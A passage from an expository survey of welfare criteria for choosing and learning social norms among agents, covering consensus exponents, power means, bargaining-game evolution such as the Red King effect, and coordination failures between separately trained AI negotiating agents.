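The same p can also produce different compromises in different data. The point halfway between the utilitarian and egalitarian results was near p = 3 in the Dutch survey and between 2 and 3 in the European one. The results became practically egalitarian at p = 13 or 15 in the Dutch survey, but at 6 or 7 in the European one. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to plot the distances to the utilitarian and egalitarian results before choosing p.

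### Rules between the sum and the minimum

A similar family of rules works on payoffs instead of distances. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses the power mean, which for n positive payoffs and an exponent q is:

((u₁^q + … + uₙ^q) / n)^(1/q)

The power mean covers the same range as the α-fair training objectives described earlier, from the average at q = 1 through the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, at q = 0 to the minimum at q = −∞. A lower exponent is more egalitarian here, whereas with distances a higher one is. In the five-agent example, norm A, with payoffs of (10, 10, 10, 10, 1), scores higher than norm B, with payoffs of (7, 7, 7, 7, 5), when q is above about 0.09, and lower when q is below that.

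The value of q determines how much a gain for one agent counts relative to the same gain for another. A small gain for an agent with a payoff of 1 counts 10^(1 − q) times as much as the same gain for an agent with a payoff of 10. The two gains count equally at q = 1, but the worse-off agent's gain counts ten times as much at q = 0 and a hundred times as much at q = −1. *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2026) cites a theorem that any welfare rule meeting four axioms, including continuity, must be a power mean, possibly with different weights for different agents, so a designer who accepts the axioms can choose only q and the weights.

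Power means don't generally work with negative payoffs, such as those of the permanent cleaners in Cleanup. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) describes two other families of welfare functions that range from the sum to the minimum. Kolm welfare depends on the differences between payoffs instead of their ratios, so it works with negative payoffs. Gini welfare weights payoffs by rank, with the largest weight on the lowest. Equal weights give the sum, and all the weight on the lowest payoff gives the minimum.

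A simple Gini-type rule scores each norm by its total plus λ times its minimum, which resembles the mixture of total and largest loss in Elessar. Norm A scores 41 + λ and norm B scores 33 + 5λ, so B wins if λ is above 2. The norm that pays everyone 1.1 scores 5.5 + 1.1λ and beats A only if λ is above 355. With λ at 10, the designer would accept the move from A to B but not the near-worthless improvement that maximin requires. λ is also easier to defend than an exponent because it has a plain meaning, which is the most the designer will take off the total to raise the minimum by 1.

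### Extreme and misreported positions

At p = ∞, a single person can shift the consensus by exaggerating. Suppose nine people rate a norm 0.2 and the tenth thinks it deserves 0.6. If everyone is honest, the consensus is 0.4 and the norm fails. If the tenth person reports 1.0, the consensus rises to the 0.6 that person wants, and the norm passes. The same lie would raise the mean only from 0.24 to 0.28 and would not move the median.

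If one of the nine retaliates by reporting 0, the consensus falls to 0.5 and the norm fails again. The consensus is then the middle of the scale, whatever people really think. The Dutch survey also produced a consensus in the middle of the scale, without anyone having to lie.

The limits of the scale restrict how far a country can exaggerate. If Georgia had reported 1 instead of 0.94, the European consensus would have risen only from 0.58 to 0.61. Leaving Georgia out would have lowered it to 0.545, because Montenegro, at 0.87, would then have had the highest value.

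Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location*, studied the same problem for a planner who places a facility on a line and wants it close to everyone. Choosing the median report gives nobody a reason to lie, and it produces a distance of at most 2^(1 − 1/p) times the smallest possible one. That factor is 1 at p = 1, about 1.41 at p = 2 and 2 at p = ∞. They proved that no other rule can guarantee a lower factor without using chance or giving someone a reason to lie. The first ten-person example reaches this limit for p = ∞, since the largest gap is 0.8 at the median and 0.4 at the midpoint.

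Value systems have many entries. A designer can take the median of each entry separately, a rule that *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) analyses for two dimensions. Setting p = 1 does this. The egalitarian end is therefore a poor choice where the designer can't check people's reports, even for someone with egalitarian aims.

### Why closeness is not welfare

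Even with honest reports, the egalitarian consensus would not be equivalent to Rawlsian maximin because, as in Elessar, the person with the largest gap need not be the worst-off. In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) recommend p = ∞ for decisions that matter greatly to a minority, such as replacing stairs with ramps. But a wheelchair user may have ordinary values, while the furthest outlier may be someone who opposes all public spending, including on ramps. Setting p to ∞ would then move the consensus towards that person instead of the wheelchair user.

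They also suggest an intermediate p to correct for low turnout among poorer citizens in votes on city budgets. This has the same weakness, because it helps poorer citizens only if their values are unusual. Giving these citizens more weight would address the problem directly.

Calling p = 1 "utilitarian" also overstates its link to the sum criterion. *FLIGHT* (2025), a paper on facility location, defines a person's utility as the negative of distance raised to the power p, and adds up the utilities. On this reading, the consensus for any finite p maximises a sum of utilities, and p describes how quickly people's losses grow with distance. If doubling the distance quadruples the loss, the sum criterion favours the mean, not the median.

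A further difficulty is that a consensus on values need not lead to decisions anyone supports. Suppose two people judge a norm by safety and freedom:

| | Weight on safety | Weight on freedom | Norm's rating for safety | Norm's rating for freedom | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.08 |
| Second person | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| Mean of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

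Both people would reject the norm, but their consensus supports it. Moving from p = 2 to p = ∞ doesn't change this, because the midpoint between two people is also their mean. Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a principle called minimal decision divergence, which says the consensus should lead to decisions as close as possible to those of the individuals. A designer choosing norms has good reason to prefer this principle, since the agents have to live under the norm itself rather than the averages used to choose it.

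### Combining several exponents

In *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024) present a method that lets a group use several values of p at once, for instance because its members favour different principles. They tested the method on a forest plan in Lycksele, Sweden. Seven people who used the forest for recreation had compared the importance of five criteria for the plan, two at a time.

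Simply adding the distances for p = 1 and p = ∞ gave the same result as using p = 1 alone, because the p = 1 distance is the total of 175 gaps and came to 184.17, while the p = ∞ distance is a single gap of 4. Salas-Molina and colleagues therefore divided each distance by the lowest value it could reach on its own before adding them.

| Exponents | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 6.00 |
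| 2 | 1.20 | 4.57 |
| ∞ | 3.03 | 4.00 |
| 1 and ∞, simply added | 1.05 | 6.00 |
| 1 and ∞, rescaled | 1.13 | 4.00 |

The rescaled combination had the same largest gap as p = ∞ but a far smaller average gap. Most of the apparent increase in the average gap under the egalitarian consensus therefore came from leaving the other gaps larger than necessary, as with the European judgements of divorce, rather than from protecting the person furthest away. Giving even a small weight to the total gap would avoid this.

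But rescaling doesn't always produce a compromise. In the first ten-person example, the rescaled score is 0.8/0.8 + 0.8/0.4 = 3 at the median of 0.2 and 4/0.8 + 0.4/0.4 = 6 at the midpoint of 0.6. The score rises steadily in between, so minimising it again gives the median. Salas-Molina and colleagues also acknowledge that values of p other than 1, 2 and ∞ are hard to interpret.

### Separate agreements for separate groups

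In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) allow several agreements instead of aiming for a single consensus. Each agent states its value system and how far it is willing to move from it. Two agents link if their value systems are close enough for both. Each agent then repeatedly adjusts the numbers in its value system towards those of the agents it is linked to, while a pull towards its original position limits the change. Links break when two agents drift too far apart, and each group that remains connected settles on its own agreement.

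An agent's utility falls with the square of its distance from the agreement, and falls faster for the values it cares about most:

utility = −Σ ((agreed number − own number) / (1 − own weight on the value))²

Each group maximises the sum of its members' utilities. The method is therefore utilitarian within groups, and protects outliers by letting them leave.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied it to value systems from the same two surveys, with 876 people in the Dutch data. They set the agents' tolerance at the quartiles of the distances between pairs. The lowest quartile produced 45 Dutch groups, many with a single member, while the median produced 8 and the upper quartile 3. With the median tolerance, one group ranked becoming a sustainable energy provider for the whole country as its top policy, and another group ranked the same policy last.

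The European countries split into 11 groups at the lowest quartile and two at the median. One median group was mainly Eastern European, plus Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity. The other was mainly Western European and leaned towards permissiveness. The paper attributes the more favourable judgements of divorce and same-sex parenthood to the religious group, but the country data indicate the opposite, so the labels seem to have been swapped.

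Utilities were substantially higher under separate agreements than under a single consensus at p = 1 or p = ∞. This is weak evidence for separate agreements, because smaller groups can almost always get closer to their members' views, and an agent alone in its group gets a perfect score. The comparison also measured success by squared distance, which favours means, but left out the single consensus at p = 2.

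In the first ten-person example, any tolerance below 0.8 leaves the tenth person in a group of one, and the norm then applies only to that person. Separate norms work well if people can follow them without affecting one another. For example, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could offer different energy policies in different areas. Separate norms don't work for choosing a side of the road, because drivers from the two groups would collide.

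## Division norms that no one steers

A designer who picks an exponent for a consensus is choosing a criterion, but many norms emerge without that choice, among agents that learn only from their own payoffs. Norms for dividing a resource show clearly what such learning produces, because the sum criterion often ranks an equal and an unequal division the same, while maximin ranks the equal one higher.

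### The demand game

In the demand game, two agents divide a resource of 10. Each claims 4, 5 or 6 without knowing the other's claim. Both agents get what they claimed if the claims add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The table gives the first agent's payoff and then the second's.

| First agent's claim | Second claims 4 | Second claims 5 | Second claims 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
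| 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Neither agent can gain by changing its claim alone if both claim 5, or if one claims 6 and the other 4. Both divisions total 10, so the sum criterion ranks them equally. The total falls below 10 only when coordination fails, as when two claims of 4 leave 2 unclaimed or two claims of 6 leave both agents with nothing. Maximin favours the equal split because the lowest payoff is then 5 instead of 4. The sum criterion would favour it too if the payoffs were amounts of a resource with diminishing returns.

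When all the agents look alike, 6 and 4 cannot be a norm, because nobody can tell who should claim 6. A common model of how such a population learns is the replicator dynamic, in which agents imitate whatever has worked well for others:

new share of a claim = old share × (average payoff of that claim / average payoff of all agents)

*Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) explains that the population then ends up either with everyone claiming 5 or with a mixture of agents who claim 4 and agents who claim 6. In the mixture, two-thirds claim 4, so a claim of 6 succeeds two-thirds of the time and earns 4 on average, the same as a claim of 4, which always succeeds. Every agent averages 4 and each pair averages 8 in total, so both criteria favour the equal split over the mixture. The equal split is also the more likely outcome in a similar game with claims of 3, 5 and 7,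 according to *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019).

### Classes from arbitrary tags

Unequal norms become possible once agents can tell two groups apart. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) let agents claim 30, 50 or 70 out of 100. Each agent remembers its opponents' recent claims and makes the claim that would have earned the most against them, though it occasionally chooses at random. Agents do not imitate one another.

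Suppose an agent remembers ten claims of 70, four of 50 and six of 30. A claim of 30 would have succeeded in all twenty meetings, for an average of 30. A claim of 50 would have succeeded in ten, for an average of 25, and a claim of 70 in six, for an average of 21. The agent therefore claims 30, and its opponent remembers that low claim.

Axtell and colleagues then labelled 50 agents dark and 50 light. The labels had no effect on abilities or payoffs, but each agent kept separate memories of dark and light opponents. In one run, after 225 periods, most agents split evenly with their own kind, but when the two groups met, dark agents claimed 70 and light agents 30. Leaving out random claims, dark agents averaged about 60 over all their meetings and light agents about 40. The norm then sustained itself, because an agent does best to claim 30 if it remembers opponents claiming 70, and vice versa.

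In another run, the dark agents again took the larger share, and the light agents failed to agree among themselves, with some claiming 70 and others 30. The sum criterion ranks this state below the first one because of what the light agents waste when they meet one another. A dark agent gets 40 more than a light one when the two meet, but this does not affect the total.

These runs show that meaningless labels can produce classes, but not how often they do, because Axtell and colleagues describe single runs from different starting points. Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, doubts that the classes emerge without an initial bias. In his version, agents learn from what their own claims have earned, much like Q-learning agents. Unequal norms were stable once established, but they never arose from unbiased random starts, only when one group already leaned towards high claims.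 Weisbuch concludes that the model explains how discrimination lasts, for example long after an invasion, but not how it begins.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an unbiased start. Bruner drew starting populations at random from all possible mixtures of claims, including many where one group happens to demand more. With two groups of equal size and claims of 4, 5 and 6, nearly 60% of runs ended in an equal split. The rest ended with one group claiming 6 and the other 4, and each group got the larger share equally often. Chance differences at the start can therefore be enough to create an unequal norm, even if none arises when both groups begin close to indifference.

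### How a small group learns to accept less

Bruner's main result concerns groups of unequal size. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population and agents meet at random. A minority member meets the majority in 90% of its encounters, while a majority member meets the minority in only 10%. How a minority member treats the other group therefore has a large effect on its payoff, and how a majority member does so has a small one. Under the replicator dynamic, behaviour changes faster when it makes more difference to payoffs, so the minority adapts to the majority faster than the reverse. This can work against the minority as follows:

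1. At the start, each group's claims are spread evenly over 4, 5 and 6. Against such opponents, a claim of 4 pays 4, a claim of 5 pays 3.33 on average and a claim of 6 pays 2.
2. The minority quickly learns to claim 4 from the majority, whose own claims have barely changed.
3. Majority members now find that the minority nearly always claims 4, so a claim of 6 pays 6. They slowly learn to make it.
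4. Once the majority claims 6, a minority member that claims 5 gets nothing. No minority member can gain by resisting alone.

If the groups learn at the same speed from the same start, both also move towards 4 at first, but the share of claims of 6 falls from 33% to 15% after two rounds of the replicator formula. A claim of 5 then yields 4.25 on average, and both groups go on to adopt it.

When the minority made up 1% of the population, about 62% of Bruner's runs ended with the minority accepting 4, and fewer than 7% ended with the majority doing so. Slightly under a third ended in an equal split. Bruner calls this the cultural Red King effect, after a finding in biology that the slower-evolving of two cooperating species can get the better deal. The name plays on the Red Queen effect, in which the faster-evolving species gains.

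The sum criterion ranks all three outcomes equally, whatever the group sizes. Maximin distinguishes between them, and if each agent's payoff is averaged over all its meetings, its ranking also depends on which group concedes. The table assumes a 10% minority and an equal split within each group.

| Norm between the groups | Minority member's average | Majority member's average | Population average |
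|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Minority accepts 4 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Majority accepts 4 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5 |

If an equal split is not possible, maximin favours the norm in which the majority accepts 4, because each majority member then concedes in only one meeting in ten. Learning tends to produce the opposite norm, in which the minority accepts 4, and majority rule also favours it over both alternatives. The minority loses under this norm without any rise in the total, whereas the usual complaint about maximising the sum is that it sacrifices a minority for a larger total.

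O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, found the same pattern in small populations of agents that respond to remembered claims, as in the model with dark and light agents. She varied the low claim, with the high claim making up the rest of the 10. The effect appeared with low claims of 3, 4 and 4.5, and was stronger for higher low claims. With a low claim of 4.5 and a large enough majority, the larger group was nearly certain to get the larger share. The effect is therefore most reliable when the minority loses least, getting 4.5 instead of 5.

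Some evidence also comes from people. In *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019), 112 participants bargained repeatedly for real money in 14 trials. Minority members earned less on average, and the gap appeared as participants learned to bargain. The difference was statistically significant, but 14 trials is a small sample for an outcome that depends on how a whole group develops.

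### When the effect disappears or reverses

The minority loses out because a low claim is safe and yields enough to be worth learning early. When O'Connor lowered the low claim to 1 or 2, the effect reversed and the larger group became more likely to concede. This fits a simple calculation of average payoffs. Against opponents whose claims are evenly spread, a low claim of L yields L, while the high claim of 10 − L succeeds a third of the time and yields (10 − L)/3, so the high claim is better if L is below 2.5. But the reversal was weak, because a claim of 5 yields 3.33 against the same opponents, more than either the low or the high claim, and most runs ended in an equal split.

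The minority also did better in a game where neither option is safe. In Bruner's example, two groups prefer different meeting places, and agents get nothing if they go to different places. When the minority made up 5% of the population, over 64% of runs ended at its preferred place. Quick learning helped the minority because its best response to the majority's early behaviour was often its own preferred option. Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, found that which group gains in coercive bargaining also depends on the game, and that majorities have the advantage when conflict is high.

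The effect also depends on the learning rule. It vanished when Bruner had the same share of each group switch to its best response in every period, because both groups then adapted equally fast. It would return if the same number of agents switched in each group, since that number would be a larger share of the minority. The effect can also disappear when agents mistake which group their partners belong to. With a 25% minority, an equal split became overwhelmingly likely once agents made this mistake more than 5% of the time.

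Having agents meet mostly within their own group did not make the unequal norm less likely. If a 20% minority and an 80% majority both cut their meetings with outsiders by a fifth, minority members still meet outsiders four times as often as majority members do. But the cut means minority members concede less often, so their average payoff rises.

Some realistic additions make the minority worse off. When O'Connor gave agents a choice of nine claims, from 1 to 9, the minority had a small advantage. This became a disadvantage when she made agents risk-averse by having each extra unit be worth less to them than the last. Her utility function lowers the best reply to evenly spread claims from 5 to 3. Suspicion of strangers has a similar effect. With a low claim of 3 and a 90% majority, the majority got the larger share in about 20% of runs when agents made random first claims. This rose to about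 85% as agents became more likely to open with a high claim against a group they had never met.

The group that learns faster need not be small or weak. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models how senior and junior researchers settle who is listed first on a paper. When senior researchers contribute more, they lose more from a failed collaboration, so they adapt faster. They learn to give up first authorship even when they may deserve it, and the norm comes to favour junior researchers.

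### Which contracts last longest

A population can leave a norm if enough agents happen to deviate from it at the same time. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, asked which norms would best survive such deviations, using a game in which members of different classes each name a contract. If they all name the same one, it takes effect. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. Agents usually repeat their last choice or name the contract that would give them the highest payoff given what the other classes named in the previous period, but occasionally they name one at random.

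One of Young's examples concerns property in marriage. If the husband is sole owner, men get 5 and women 1, and if the wife is, the payoffs are reversed. Joint ownership gives 3 to each. Suppose male ownership is the norm, but a share q of the men name joint ownership by mistake. A woman expects 3q from naming joint ownership and 1 − q from naming male ownership, so women switch once q exceeds 1/4. Moving from joint to male ownership takes more mistakes. If a share q of the women name male ownership by mistake, men switch only when 5q exceeds 3(1 − q), which requires q to be more than 3/8.

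With 100 men and 100 women, that means 26 mistakes in one direction and 38 in the other. When mistakes are rare and independent, 38 at once are far less likely than 26. As the probability of a mistake approaches zero, the share of time the population spends under joint ownership approaches 100%. Young calls a norm with this long-run advantage stochastically stable.

Joint ownership has the same total payoff as the alternatives here, 6, but it would remain stable as long as each partner received more than √5, or about 2.24. At 2.5 each, the sum criterion favours sole ownership, by 6 to 5, while both maximin and the long-run dynamics favour joint ownership. At 2 each, maximin still favours joint ownership but the dynamics favour sole ownership, so the dynamics are close to maximin but not identical to it.

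Young's general theorem states how close. He rescales each class's payoffs so that failing to agree is worth 0 and the class's best contract is worth 1, and calls the result its satisfaction. Every stable contract is efficient, meaning that no other contract is better for all the classes. It is also approximately maximin in satisfaction. For two classes, the less satisfied one gets at least:

(w⁺ − ρ) / (1 + ρ), where ρ = w⁻(1 − (w⁺)²) / ((1 + w⁻)(w⁺ + w⁻))

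Here w⁺ is the highest satisfaction that any contract guarantees to both classes. Each class has a lowest satisfaction it can get when the other class has its best contract, and w⁻ is the larger of these two values. In the property example, w⁺ is 0.6 and w⁻ is 0.2, so the theorem guarantees the less satisfied class about 0.41. If each class's best contract left the other with 0.02, the guarantee would rise to 0.57. The stable contract must therefore be closer to maximin when each class's best contract is worse for the other.

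If the possible payoffs form a continuous convex set, the approximation becomes exact. According to *Conventional Contracts* (Young 1998), the process then selects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives all sides the same fraction of their best possible payoff and makes that fraction as large as possible.

These results assume classes of equal size, random mistakes in any direction and no payoff when agents fail to agree. They also assume that agents can meet anyone from the other classes and learn about many past choices. Most importantly, the results describe what happens when mistakes are very rare and time is unlimited.

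### Who makes the mistakes

The assumption about mistakes can determine which contract is stable. In the property example, male ownership gives way to joint ownership because men propose a contract that is worse for them and women accept. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, find this implausible as an account of economic conflict, where people usually depart from a norm to get something better. They let agents deviate only towards contracts they would prefer, and compare the outcomes for three contracts between two classes:

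| Payoffs | Total | Lowest payoff | Lowest fraction of own best | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 60) | 65 | 5 | 0.14 | 300 |
| (12, 20) | 32 | 12 | 0.33 | 240 |
| (36, 1) | 37 | 1 | 0.02 | 36 |

With random mistakes, the stable contract is (12, 20), which is also the maximin choice. With intentional deviations, it is (5, 60), which has the highest product and the highest total of payoffs. The result depends on which side's deviations cause change.

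Even with random mistakes, the stable norm agrees with Rawlsian maximin partly because of how the payoffs happen to be scaled. Multiplying the first class's payoffs by 10 gives (50, 60), (120, 20) and (360, 1). Nobody's best reply changes, so the same contract, now (120, 20), remains stable. But maximin now favours (50, 60), and the sum favours (360, 1). The stable contract is egalitarian only in the sense that each class gets a similar fraction of its own best outcome. Young notes the resemblance to Rawls's difference principle but points out that Rawls compared primary goods, not utilities. The agents in the model make no comparisons between people.

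The scale does matter if agents make mistakes less often when they stand to lose more. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* shows that when deviations are intentional and become rarer as the loss from them grows, the long-run norm gives each side an equal gain. This norm is much closer to maximin on actual payoffs, but the result requires another assumption about how people depart from a norm.

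### Early norms and lasting norms

Minority disadvantage and long-run equality can both occur in the same population. These findings are compatible because Bruner and O'Connor mostly look at which norm a population reaches first, while Young looks at which norm it would spend the most time under if it could keep moving between norms forever.

In the demand game, equality can have only a small long-run advantage. Under a norm of 6 and 4, the group claiming 6 does better to claim 5 once the share q of the other group claiming 5 exceeds one sixth, because 6(1 − q) is then less than 5. An equal split breaks when more than a fifth of one group claims 6, because the other group then does better to claim 4. The equal split takes slightly more mistakes to break, so it prevails in the limit. For claims of 3, 5 and 7, the thresholds are 2/7 for the unequal norm and 2/5 for the equal split. This unequal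 norm takes more mistakes to break than the norm of 6 and 4 because the favoured group loses more by settling for 5.

Axtell and colleagues proved that equality within and between their groups is stochastically stable when memories are long, the population is much larger than the memory length and random claims are rare. They also found that reaching it could take extremely long. Even without labels, ten agents with a memory of 13 claims and a 10% rate of random choices took more than 100,000 periods on average to move from the mixed state to the equal split, and this time grew exponentially with memory length and population size. They did not measure how long class norms last, because changes were too rare to study even with ten agents of each type. In Weisbuch's model, unequal norms are permanent. A simulation that runs for a few thousand rounds will therefore usually show only the norm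 that emerges first.

Learning speed can also affect which norm lasts. O'Connor describes an earlier model by Young in which two groups play the demand game with memories of different lengths. The group with the shorter memory gets less in the long run because it reacts more readily to the other side's mistakes. Equality is therefore the long-run outcome only if the groups have similar memory lengths, as well as similar attitudes to risk.

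But being small can help a minority in the long run. In the model of Naidu and colleagues, a given share of a small group is only a few agents, so enough of them may deviate together to force a change. If payoffs equal shares of the resource and claims can be divided very finely, their formula gives a group of 20 facing a group of 80 a stable share of 80%. This is the reverse of the Red King effect, but agents in this model respond to the whole opposite group's behaviour, so neither side learns faster by meeting the other more often. In a population with random meetings and mistakes, both effects would operate, and neither model shows which would prevail.

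A designer who wants an equal split can't count on one emerging over time, but can change the conditions under which agents learn. Having the same share of each group update at a time removes the minority's disadvantage in Bruner's best-response model, but unequal norms can still arise by chance. Hiding the labels rules out class norms, but the agents might then end up in the mixture of high and low claims, where everyone averages 4. The worst-off do no better there than under a norm of 6 and 4, and the total is lower.

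## When agents trained on different welfare criteria meet

The agents in the earlier cases either learned together or received their criteria from a single designer. Two companies could instead train negotiating agents separately, one to maximise the total payoff and the other to protect the worse-off side, and then deploy them without agreeing on a criterion. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this clash normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In their experiments, two agents that were each willing to cooperate could both end up with nothing.

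### A game with two defensible norms

The simplest example is a version of a standard game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. The table gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

| First agent's choice | Second chooses Bach | Second chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Either concert can be a norm, because once both agents choose it, neither gains by switching alone. The sum favours Bach by 5 to 4, while maximin favours Stravinsky because its lowest payoff is 2 instead of 1. If one agent follows the sum and the other follows maximin, they go to different concerts and both get 0, which is worse for each of them than either norm. An agent that maximises Nash welfare, the product of the payoffs, would instead favour tossing a coin between the concerts, which gives average payoffs of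 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

Stastny and colleagues call a game a bargaining problem if it has several stable, efficient outcomes and the agents prefer different ones. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would benefit one agent without harming the other. The problem is symmetric if swapping the agents' payoffs in any possible outcome gives a result that is also possible, and asymmetric otherwise. The concert game is asymmetric because (4, 1) is possible but (1, 4) is not. If the two concerts gave payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a coin toss would give each agent an average of 2.5. Maximin would favour the coin toss, and the payoffs would sum to 5 with or without it, so the two criteria would not conflict.

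The two criteria also favour the same norms in the driving game and the prisoner's dilemma, so agents trained on different criteria would have nothing to disagree about in those games.

Even in an asymmetric game, the criteria rule out some of the norms an agent might demand. If the two possible norms give the agents payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second agent prefers the second norm, but no criterion that treats the agents alike and favours efficient outcomes would select it. Normative disagreement is about norms that at least one such criterion supports.

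### Four games and two ways of learning

Stastny and colleagues used two games with a single cooperative outcome and two asymmetric bargaining problems. The first two were a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent each get 1 for any coin they pick up but lose 2 when the other takes a coin of their colour. The bargaining problems were the concert game, also repeated, and a version of the Coin Game in which the agents must reach one coin together to take it, and only the agent of the matching colour can take the other. Always taking the shared coin gives the highest total payoff but benefits one agent more. A more equal norm lets the other agent sometimes take its private coin.

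One of the learning methods, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, requires a welfare criterion. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises the criterion and a punishment policy that minimises its partner's reward. During play, it compares the partner's reward with what the partner would have received by following the cooperative policy, and punishes the partner if it gained by deviating. The other method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), has no explicit welfare criterion. Each agent pursues its own reward but takes into account how changes to its policy affect what the other agent learns.

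For the first method, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues used two criteria in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021. One was the sum of the agents' rewards. The other was a fairness criterion equal to the sum minus β times the gap between the agents' accumulated rewards, with older rewards counting for less. They explain that they chose these two largely for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them. With the payoffs of a single round, Bach scores 5 − 3β on the fairness criterion and Stravinsky scores 4, so Stravinsky wins when β is above 1/3. Above that value the fairness criterion agrees with maximin here, but it doesn't always. With β above 2.2, it would favour (2, 2) over (10, 5), which maximin would never do.

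### What a mismatch costs

The draft gives the average payoffs in the concert game. Agents from the same training run had learned together, while agents from different runs met only after training.

| Method and criterion | Training runs | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, both sum | Same | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat, both sum | Different | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both fairness | Same | 2.00 | 2.00 |
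| Tit-for-tat, both fairness | Different | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | Different | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Same | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA | Different | 1.30 | 0.70 |

Agents with the same criterion lost little or nothing by training separately, but those with different criteria lost everything, regardless of which agent had which criterion. If the first agent follows the fairness criterion and the second maximises the sum, each insists on the concert its partner prefers and they still end up at different concerts, so selfishness can't explain the failure.

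Tit-for-tat does not help because a partner at the wrong concert gains nothing, so the agent does not treat the partner's choice as defection. It neither punishes the partner nor adapts, and both agents repeat their choices. With only two actions and no way to respond, total failure is almost inevitable. The published experiments also left out runs in which agents trained on the sum had learned the equal outcome instead, so the zeros show how bad a mismatch can be but not how often one would occur.

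The LOLA results are more surprising because nobody gave those agents conflicting criteria. Some pairs learned to choose Bach, some to choose Stravinsky, and some to alternate. When agents from different runs met, their combined payoff fell from 4.03 to 2.00. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs all cooperated.

For the bargaining version of the Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues report a score instead of payoffs. For each criterion, they calculate how much of the possible improvement over complete failure a pair of agents achieved, then keep the higher of the two. A score of 1 means the outcome was the best possible by at least one criterion.

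Separately trained pairs scored 0.82 when both agents followed the sum criterion and 0.95 when both followed fairness. Mismatched pairs scored 0.12 with one assignment of the criteria and 0.92 with the reverse, probably because only one of these pairings leads to punishment. If the agent that gains less from shared coins follows fairness, it sometimes takes its private coin, and a partner that follows the sum treats this as defection. With the criteria reversed, the agent that gains more would tolerate this, but the agent that gains less doesn't do it. Stastny and colleagues confirm that agents sometimes punished partners for following another criterion, but they don't explain the difference between the two mismatched scores.

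A mismatch can therefore be almost harmless when each agent's criterion favours its partner, unless the agents must make identical choices, as in the concert game.

### Adapting to a partner's norm

Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. In their definition, a norm includes a way to detect deviations and a response to them, as well as the expected behaviour. Their adaptive version of tit-for-tat has a list of acceptable criteria instead of just one:

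1. The agent starts with one criterion from its list.
2. If its partner seems to be following a different criterion, the agent picks again from the list at random.
3. If its partner is defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

The second step has to come before the third, or the agent would punish a partner that was trying to be fair. To tell the two cases apart, the agent has to work out what a partner following each criterion would do, so it needs to know the partner's payoffs as well as its own.

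Picking at random also matters because if two flexible agents each switched to the other's criterion, the one at the Bach concert would go to Stravinsky and the other to Bach, and they would miss each other again. If each picks one of two criteria at random, they match half the time, so they need two attempts on average. An agent could also give more weight to the criteria its partner is likely to use, or to those it prefers itself.

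In the concert game, coordination failed only when the agents' lists had no criterion in common. In the bargaining Coin Game, the worst pairing's score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the agent that had followed only the sum could also accept fairness. The score was 0.69 when only the fairness agent could accept both criteria, and 0.91 when both agents could.

The agent accepts any criterion on its list, so the designer decides in advance which norms are acceptable. A sensible minimum is that each criterion should treat the agents alike, which rules out demanding (1, 11) when (15, 10) is available. This requirement does not settle whether an agent should accept a norm that is fair by some standard but halves its own side's payoff.

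### Why flexibility can be exploited

The working draft shows the risk with a simpler procedure, in which agents announce their lists before playing. If the lists overlap, the agents follow a random criterion from the overlap. Otherwise, they follow incompatible default policies. This gives the following payoffs in the concert game:

| First agent accepts | Second accepts only the sum | Second accepts only fairness | Second accepts either |
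|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sum | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Only fairness | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Either | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If its partner is flexible, the first agent gets 4 by accepting only the sum as a welfare criterion and 3 by being flexible too. The second agent gets 2 by accepting only fairness and 1.5 by being flexible. If each accepts only its own criterion because it expects the other to be flexible, both get nothing.

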